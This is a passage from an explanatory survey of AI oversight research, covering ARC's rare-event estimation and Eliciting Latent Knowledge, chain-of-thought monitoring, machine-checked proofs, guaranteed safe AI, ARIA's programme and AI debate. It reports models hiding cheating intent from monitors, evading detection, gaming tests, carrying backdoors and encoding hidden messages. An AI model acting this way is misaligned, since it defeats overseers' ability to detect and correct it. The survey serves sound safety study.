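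Wu and Hilton tested two approaches on small transformers, with a very simple target: the model's top choice for the next fragment of text had to be a particular fragment. The first approach searches for inputs that produce the target, then corrects for the search favoring unusual inputs. The second extrapolates from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. Both did better than sampling, and the search did best.

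That result is less encouraging than it looks, because a search only helps if it can find the bad inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that cryptographic backdoors can give a model triggers that no realistic search would uncover. The second approach could in principle detect such a backdoor, but it performed worse.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) improves on the search by splitting a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion might become nine stages, with one input in ten passing each. A program can estimate the probability of passing each stage from a modest number of samples. The method needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to producing the target, so, like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, it would miss a flaw that only one exact phrase triggers.

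ARC has moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, describes ARC's matching sampling principle, a conjecture that whatever people can estimate by running a network on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well from the network's structure.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* supports the conjecture in one case. An MLP is a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Wilson Wu, Christiano and their colleagues estimate such a network's average output without running it. Like bound propagation, their method goes through the network one layer at a time. It carries forward a description of the distribution of the results, including averages, spread and finer details of shape, whereas a verifier would carry forward only limits.

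For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes a number of operations proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. The new method takes a number proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the width of the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare outputs, sometimes estimating probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30% with about as much arithmetic as N samples would take.

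All of these networks were untrained, with random weights, so they had no hidden disposition to find. Training creates connections between units that the method does not track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the next step to be much harder. For that step, ARC hopes to generate "advice" during training that identifies which connections matter, and to update this advice each time the weights change. The method also works less well on deeper networks, and its programs often take longer to run than sampling, even when they do less arithmetic.

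ARC has since organised a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director describes the whole programme as "an ambitious bet". If the programme succeeds, developers could train a model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was acceptably small, even if the catastrophe never occurred in training. ARC acknowledges that this also requires a precise way to score outcomes as good or bad. If the score depends on how outcomes look to people, a system could score well by misleading them.

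### Getting a model to report what it knows

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions that lead to a video people would approve of.

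Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, so that the video still appears to show the diamond in place. The predictor could foresee that video only by modelling the thief and the photograph, so its internal numbers must somewhere contain the information that the diamond is gone. The developers want to train a reporter, an additional network that reads those numbers and answers the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

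Researchers can train a reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and reports that.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
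| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | "No" | "Yes" |

People can supply correct answers for the first two rows, where the reporters agree. The reporters differ in the third row, but people are fooled in that case. Training adjusts a network according to its answers, so these cases give it no basis for favouring the translator. If the training data includes a few cases like the third, labelled with the wrong answer, training will favour the simulator, because the simulator reproduces people's mistakes.

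Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies, and rejected a remedy whenever they could describe a plausible way it could still result in a human simulator.

Giving people more sensors, more time and AI assistants would let them label harder cases correctly. But the reporter could learn to simulate these better-informed people, and it would then fail on any trick they still couldn't detect. The problem therefore returns when the capability gap is large enough.

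Other remedies penalise features that a human simulator seems likely to have. Developers could favour simple reporters, on the grounds that looking up a fact is simpler than imitating a person. But the predictor may represent the world in terms so unlike ours that translating them is very complicated. It may also already contain a model of human observers, which a simulator could reuse while staying simple. Favouring fast reporters has a similar problem, because a rough simulation of a person might take less computing than a full translation. Developers could instead penalise a reporter for relying on the parts of the predictor that represent the video, but a simulator could then reconstruct the video from information elsewhere in the predictor.

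They also considered rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI system predict events in the vault. A false belief about the diamond should be less useful for this than the truth. But the two systems could develop a code in which the reporter's answers match what people believe while the exact wording carries the real information.

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but none of the proposals solved the problem to ARC's standard.

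That standard covers the worst case, so a method that fails it may still work in practice. Mallen and Belrose tested this in 2023 with language models trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal numbers could usually recover the right answer, and they did fairly well even on questions harder than those in their training data. This is good evidence that models can carry the truth internally in an easily readable form while outputting something else. However, people knew the answers to all of these questions, and training had not rewarded the models for obscuring their internal numbers.

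In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to do without human answers. They looked for a pattern in a model's internal numbers that, like truth, never scores a statement and its negation both high or both low. The following year, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many other patterns also fit this description. In one experiment, the method picked out the opinion of a character in the text. A human simulator would pass the same test, since a person's mistaken beliefs can be consistent.

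ARC later proposed checking whether an output looks good for the usual reason. In ordinary cases, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If developers had a heuristic argument that explained those cases, they could check whether it also explained a new one, and raise an alarm if it did not. The photograph would set off the alarm even if nobody had thought of that trick. A harmless change, such as a new kind of camera, might also set it off, and investigators would have to work out which had happened. The idea also depends on explanations of trained networks that ARC cannot yet produce.

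### Reading a model's written reasoning

To learn what a model is doing, developers currently rely on its written chain of thought, which is an output and not part of the internals, but takes much less work to inspect. A language model does only a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so on long problems it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a harmful plan takes many steps to work out, some of those steps ought to appear in the text.

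A model's written reasoning provides evidence, but no guarantee, because it may be incomplete or misleading, and training can make it more so. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned its intention. The training had selected for text that looked innocent, much as training on human answers can select for a reporter that repeats what people believe.

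The same year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues) called reading the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI systems. Its co-authors included Jakub Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed that the method had become less reliable. Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as how far the chain of thought reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

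OpenAI also reports finding no sign of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and says that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. These findings are reassuring, but a developer who can read less of a model's reasoning also has a harder time confirming that the model behaves better. OpenAI concluded that people need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

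A change in how developers build models could weaken the method further. Fortune reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which send their results through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more computation for each fragment of text, so it needs to write down less of its reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead an effort to set an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

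A standard could keep the text in ordinary words, but people would still have to follow the argument, and Alpöge could not always follow Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis.

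## Having the AI supply proofs that a simple program can check

An overseer can ask a more capable system to supply a proof with each answer, then check the proof with a program that has no intelligence. This works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each step. There are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, too many to search blindly, so finding the right one takes insight, perhaps more than any person has. The checker only has to confirm that each of the 50 steps in the finished proof follows the rules.

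A trusted checker is a small, well-understood program that accepts or rejects a certificate without relying on trust in whoever produced it. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark mentions one that has just 350 lines of code. A brilliant prover is already far more capable than such a checker, and the gap could grow without weakening the check.

The proof is about the system's output, such as a theorem, a program or a plan, so nobody has to prove anything about the billions of weights that produced it. A checker that rejects any output without a valid proof also avoids the halting problem.

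### How a computer checks a proof

Proof assistants are programs for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean, the language of the Riemann hypothesis proof, is one of them. A very small theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, goes through it like this:

1. *Statement.* The author writes the claim in Lean's formal language: for all whole numbers a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even. "Even" has its own definition, which is that n is even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k.
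2. *Proof.* Since a and b are even, a = c + c and b = d + d for some c and d. The author offers c + d as the number that makes a + b even. That leaves the equation (c + c) + (d + d) = (c + d) + (c + d), which follows from rules for rearranging sums. Authors usually write short instructions such as "rearrange this", and a large program expands them into a complete proof.
3. *Kernel.* The kernel is Lean's trusted checker. It goes through the expanded proof and confirms that every step follows, by a fixed list of rules, from the assumptions, the definitions and theorems it has already accepted.
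4. *Verdict.* If every step passes, Lean accepts the theorem. If the author had offered c + d + 1, the two sides of the equation would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

It doesn't matter whether a professor or an untrusted AI system wrote the proof. A bad instruction, or a bug in the program that expands the instructions into a full proof, should only cause the checker to reject the proof.

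Accepting a proof still depends on some assumptions. The kernel must work correctly, which is why people ran several separate checkers on the Riemann proof. The proof also must not contain an added axiom that assumes the conclusion, or a gap marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. People can search for both. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten machine-checked results OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no uses of "sorry".

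The definitions must also mean what readers think they mean. If someone had defined "even" so that every number was even, the kernel would still have accepted the theorem, but the proof would not have established anything about even numbers.

Writing formal proofs used to require scarce human expertise, but AI systems can now do much of it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an early version of Astra found the solutions behind the August results for roughly $2,000 in total. People then wrote up the solutions with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

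### What the October proofs settled

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

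OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A proof checker's kernel would reject a step with a wrong sign however long the proof was, while a tired referee might miss it.

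Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. Infobae reports that he worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total. Other mathematicians will have to read those line by line, which may be difficult. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems.

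A Lean proof leaves people much less to check, but they still have to confirm that it proves what its authors claim. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, shows why. By OpenAI's account, its model spent 88 hours finding a solution and 17 more formalising and verifying it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper published with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem has therefore probably been proved, but no kernel has checked the argument in the paper.

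A dispute over a third problem concerns whether the statement proved is the one announced. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework underlying particle physics, exists. Proving this is part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code and affirmed the result. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, objects that the code proves only a weak kind of existence. Roughly, such a proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but does not establish enough about what the limit is like. The official description of the problem excludes such proofs as a solution. This is one critic's reading. He does not question that the proof passes the kernel, but a kernel cannot check whether the statement it proves matches OpenAI's announcement.

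The Riemann hypothesis was a better case because experts had vetted the formal statement before the proof appeared, so nobody could quietly change the statement to fit the proof. Vetting the statement first is a useful precaution whenever an AI system writes the proof, and it takes little effort as long as people know in advance what they want proved.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Unlike the truth of a theorem about prime numbers, the safety of a plan depends on what happens in the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a way to prove that plans are safe. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring that rate below 0.4%.

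Their approach has three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier checks that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

An AI system could, for example, schedule the release of water from a dam. The world model gives the probability of each possible river level, hour by hour, for any forecast and any schedule. The specification requires the chance of flooding the town downstream in the coming week to be at most one in a million. The AI proposes a schedule with a proof that it meets the specification, and the dam's operators use the schedule only if the verifier accepts the proof. Otherwise a simple backup controller runs the dam. This arrangement places no limit on how opaque or capable the AI can be.

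Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
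| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have written | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | Models formally verified against the laws of physics | Logical rules, with neural networks recognising some of the concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
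| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI in parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
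| 9 | | | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since people need to understand only the checker, not the proof. As in mathematics, checking a proof is easier than finding one, which makes the verifier the component most likely to keep working when the AI is more capable than the people overseeing it. Better AI should make proofs easier to find. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest training a prover that deals only with mathematics and computer science and never acts on the outside world, so that it would be fairly safe to use even if it were very capable.

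The other two components don't benefit from the asymmetry in the same way. A specification gets harder to write as the setting becomes more open, and people often use a measurable substitute for what they care about. The substitute may match their judgement closely in ordinary cases but fail once a system works hard to satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning.

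World models have to cover people as well as rivers, and nobody can predict exactly what people will do. The paper proposes listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. At the dam, the proof would have to hold whether or not the townspeople obeyed an evacuation order. This is sound if the set is wide enough, but the wider it is, the fewer plans will pass.

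### How far the model can be from the world

A simple bound describes the effect of an inaccurate world model. Let e be the upper limit that the verifier has certified for the probability of harm within the model. A trajectory is the complete course of events over the period in question, and each trajectory has one probability in the model and another, possibly different, in the real world. Let d be the total variation distance between these two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

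Harm is one such event. Its real probability can therefore exceed its probability in the model by at most d, and its probability in the model is at most e. So

real probability of harm ≤ e + d

At the dam, the verifier has certified an e of one in a million. Suppose the model is so good that its forecast for the next hour is never off by more than one in 10,000, whatever the situation. The errors still accumulate over the 168 hours in a week. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is certain to be safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Here that is 0.9999¹⁶⁸, or about 98.3%, so d could be as large as 1.7%.

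The guarantee for the real town is then about 1.7%, some 17,000 times weaker than the certified figure. A better proof would hardly help, because the bound would still be about 1.7% even if the verifier certified that e was zero. Reducing d to one in a million would require an hourly error below about six in a billion.

The value of d is also hard to determine. If the operators relied only on flood records, by the rule of three they would need 3 million weeks (more than 57,000 years) without an unpredicted flood to show that the model misses a flood in fewer than one week in a million. They could shorten this by using what they know about rivers and dams, but they would then rely on expert judgement about how complete that knowledge is.

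The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that any error in the model could lead it to underestimate the risk of a flood. A model that always overstated the rainfall would be inaccurate, with a large d, but it would never make a dangerous plan look safe. By building models that err in this direction, engineers can get a much better guarantee than e + d.

But d also has to hold for the plan the AI proposes, and the AI does not choose plans at random. Suppose the model is badly wrong about only one schedule in 10,000, perhaps because it omits a gate that jams when it opens too fast. A search through a million schedules will come across about 100 of these. They may well look like the best ones, since the model leaves out their main drawback. This can happen even if the AI has no bad intentions. A more capable system searches more widely, so a world model that was good enough for a weaker system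 may not be good enough for it.

### Harm that physics would rule out

In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another advocate of provable safety, proposed making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics" rather than just improbable, because no system can break those laws, however intelligent it is. Tegmark also thinks governments should ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as they ban drugs whose makers cannot quantify the side effects.

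In Max Tegmark's scheme, a person writes a specification, and a powerful AI creates a tool and a proof that the tool meets it. If the AI cannot write such a tool directly, developers train an ordinary neural network to do the job, and another program extracts the method the network has learned and rewrites it as code that people can verify. In what Tegmark calls a toy example, he and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into Python, and proved that the resulting program adds any two numbers correctly.

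Verifying a world model against the laws of physics is level 4 on the scale above. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, acknowledge that this would take an immense amount of computation. Most of what people fear is also physically possible, including a virus that could cause a pandemic. A proof would therefore have to show that a particular machine cannot make such a virus, even if someone tampers with the machine. The paper lists several narrower goals like this, including DNA synthesisers that cannot produce certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in approved places. These seem far more achievable than a proof that an AI system will do no harm.

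Some of the narrower goals depend on assumptions from outside physics. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Physics doesn't prevent an intruder from working out a secret key, so cryptographers rely on the calculation taking too long, which they believe but have not proved. A superhuman mathematician might show that such a belief is false. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, along with its Yang–Mills announcement, released what it described as a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain algorithms must be. Everyday encryption does not depend directly on that hypothesis, but the claim, if it holds up, is a reason to be cautious about proofs that rest on similar assumptions.

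### What critics doubt, and how an advocate replied

Andrew Dickson, one of the main critics, finds no precedent for proofs about the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used a formal tool to verify that bugs would not make its software fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission, so flawless software would leave the other 80%. He adds that a proof that a drone could not crash would be so valuable commercially that somebody would probably have produced one if such proofs were practical.

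He also doubts that anyone can build the world models. He argues that a program would have to simulate a new virus in a human body to predict whether it would harm people. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would lack the data to start it. A multi-year Google project to map a human brain had covered about a millionth of it.

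Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that a world model can be accurate without being precise. Guaranteeing that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, for example, doesn't require predicting the exact temperature. Likewise, she suggested, a laboratory could compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse to make any virus that might enter those cells. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies. In Omohundro's simpler version, a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.

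These replies answer the demand for a simulated body and are a good example of choosing a specification that a machine can check. They also depend heavily on the people on the board correctly judging that each permitted sequence is harmless. Ammann acknowledged that her own proposal was too hard for the technology of the time.

Social harm is even more difficult. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot whose answer might spread misinformation. Someone might post the answer online or use it in a speech, and even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context. A world model would have to include anyone who might read the answer. Ammann largely conceded this point. She did not think the approach was promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommended it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains.

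Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper and could have been a co-author, objects to this combination. He thinks advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary. He called the approach "vaporware", though he said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. His criticism seems fair when applied to the broadest claims, because a proof about an electricity grid, though valuable, doesn't limit what the same AI system does elsewhere.

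His argument that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if people had a guarantee is less convincing, because every guarantee depends on assumptions. A monitor can detect when the river stops behaving as the world model predicts, and the backup controller can then take over. Ammann noted that a proof then has to cover only a short period, which keeps modelling errors from accumulating. In the dam example, a certificate for one hour would have a d of one in 10,000 instead of 1.7%. The operators would still need a new certificate every hour and a backup that could always recover from the state the AI left behind, and recovery may be impossible once a reservoir is too full.

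A proof about a plan might not cover everything that the plan communicates. If many plans are valid, a superhuman system could choose one that carries a hidden message to another system or manipulates the person reading it. Ammann proposed requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. This would be very restrictive for most practical tasks, and she suggested limiting the number of acceptable answers where requiring a single one is impractical.

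Dalrymple and colleagues make a more general defence. They argue that if the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately, an AI system could not carry out the complicated plans people fear either. So any system powerful enough to be dangerous shows that good enough models are possible. But the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form people cannot read or audit, which is the same difficulty as in the example of the vault with the missing diamond.

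Ammann also limited the approach to AI that is too dangerous to interact with directly but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by reasoning alone. A generally superhuman system might be able to do that, and people would then have to doubt even the best-tested parts of the world model.

### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He intended this demonstration to help build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through a gatekeeper, a verifier that must approve every action.

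In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a part of the programme in which a dedicated team would have trained specialised AI to do the modelling and proving. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose AI would soon have many of the necessary skills, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

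The second aim changed too. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out a new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, because a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also now rejects the original plan's hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper protects people only from systems whose operators choose or are required to use it.

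ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and prioritized cybersecurity. In 2026 it invited teams to build the most ambitious security-critical systems that anyone could verify, and other teams to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

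The programme has narrowed its goal, though not because anyone showed that the mathematics fails. It set out to constrain what powerful AI does, and it now uses AI to write software that should withstand attack, whoever the attacker is. Such software could reduce the damage a hostile AI system can do, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the system itself.

### Programs that come with proofs

Software is a good place to start because proofs about it need much less of a world model. People have already specified how the computer running a program should behave. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components in real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard, withstood sustained attack by expert testers. The obstacle was labour, because the effort needed to prove a program correct has grown quickly with its size.

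AI systems are reducing that effort. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications written in the language Dafny, 44% of those in Verus and 27% of those in Lean. Those models were weaker than the ones that wrote OpenAI's proofs a year later, so the figures probably understate what is possible now.

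A model can pass tests without solving the problems it was given, as the model that wrote "let's hack" did with its programming tests. As Dalrymple told ARIA, a proof is much harder to fake in this way because it has to cover every case, including those that no test checks.

A system can still exploit a bad specification, and bad specifications are easy to write. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

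AI systems make such mistakes when they write specifications themselves. In 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues tested AI models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote correct code for well over half of them, but only about half of its specifications captured the task correctly, and fewer than 5% of its proofs succeeded at the first attempt. Proof-writing has improved a great deal since then. Specifications may not have improved as much, because developers can use a kernel to check a proof immediately but have no comparable way to check a specification.

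A correct specification may also leave out something that matters. Someone could prove that a login program admits only users with the right password. Even so, if the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letters are correct, an attacker can time its responses and work out the password one letter at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. A superhuman attacker would presumably find more such routes that the proof doesn't cover.

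Ammann expects people to check mainly specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and ARIA is funding tools to help them. In one promising method, an AI system looks for cases where two possible specifications disagree. For the sorting program, it might show a person the list 3, 1, 3 and ask whether the output should be 1, 3, 3 or could be an empty list. She can answer that easily, even if she could not have written the program or followed the proof. But she depends on the AI to find the cases that matter, so it would be wise to have several different systems look for them.

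With enough questions like that one, people could probably write a good specification for a sorting program, and perhaps for a firewall. Nobody knows how to do the same for advice on economic policy or the interpretation of a disputed contract. A superhuman system can explain its answer in ordinary language, but no kernel can check the explanation, so a person has to judge it.

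## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

An overseer judging an answer in ordinary language may be far less capable than the system that wrote it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to make such an overseer's judgements reliable, usually with help from AI. Ideally, such a method keeps working as systems improve, without requiring more or better human effort. In amplification, for example, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and has AI assistants answer them. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which has won. Of these methods, debate has the best-developed theory.

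Debate relies on the fact that a person can often confirm a flaw once someone points to it, even if they would never have found it themselves. If a second system is as capable as the first and gains by exposing the first system's mistakes, the person only has to settle the point on which the two disagree.

### One debate from start to finish

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Developers train both systems to win, and one system's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can catch a strong system's error.

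There are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576. Suppose that one system, the proposer, answers 82,026. The other system is the challenger, and the judge cannot count the primes herself.

1. *Claim.* The proposer states its total, 82,026.
2. *Breakdown.* The proposer has to divide the range in half and give a count for each part. It gives 43,390 for the lower half and 38,636 for the upper half. The judge checks that these add up to 82,026. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong.
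3. *Challenge.* The challenger points to the upper half, which really contains 38,635 primes. The proposer then has to divide that half in the same way, and the challenger again picks the part with the wrong count.
4. *Last step.* After 20 rounds a single number is left, say 1,000,001, which the proposer has counted as prime. The judge finds that it equals 101 × 9,901, so the proposer loses.

The judge has done 20 additions and tested one number out of more than a million. If the proposer had given the right total and the right counts, the challenger would have found no error to point out, so the proposer's best strategy is to answer correctly.

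Debates in ordinary language would follow the same pattern. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that submits a large change to a company's software. The challenger claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the challenger disputes the step that calls a shared library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the company's computers run a different version. A person can quickly look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

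A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proposer that recommends Alaska for a holiday. When the challenger suggests Bali, the proposer can object that a passport won't arrive in time, but it loses if it switches to Hawaii. Unlike people in a normal discussion, the systems can't change their minds, because each is assumed to have already chosen its best argument.

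### What a weak judge could decide in theory

To measure how much debate adds, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If a system proposes an answer and H checks it, H can settle the problems in NP, where a proposed solution is quick to check. If a challenger may also raise one objection, the proposer wins on question q when

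there is an answer x such that, for every objection y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition and, as far as anyone knows, lets H settle harder questions. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A novice cannot judge a champion program's opening move directly, but can watch two copies of the program play out the game from that move and then count the score.

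The theorem relies on the very strong assumption that debaters are optimal, meaning they always find the best move. In the prime-counting debate, the challenger has to identify which half contains the error, so it needs to be able to count the primes itself. For numbers up to 1,000 binary digits long, the debate would take only 1,000 rounds, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could ever complete. They call the result an analogy for this reason, and leave it to experiments to show whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in real debates.

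### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found several tricks that helped the dishonest side, and changed the rules to stop them. A debater could, for example, use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the organisers can save a copy of the system at the moment it makes a statement and let its opponent question the copy, which does not know how the debate has gone since.

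The researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong but neither debater can find them. If an argument has a million steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 0.01% chance of hitting the flaw. She would have to check 950,000 steps for a 95% chance. The honest debater can correctly insist that there is an error, but it cannot show her where.

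The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a correct million-step argument. In both cases she sees a long chain of reasoning, one debater that defends it, another that claims it has a hidden flaw, and a few checked steps, all of them correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. The opponent can prove that one of these two claims is false, but to identify the false claim in every round, it would have to find a factor.

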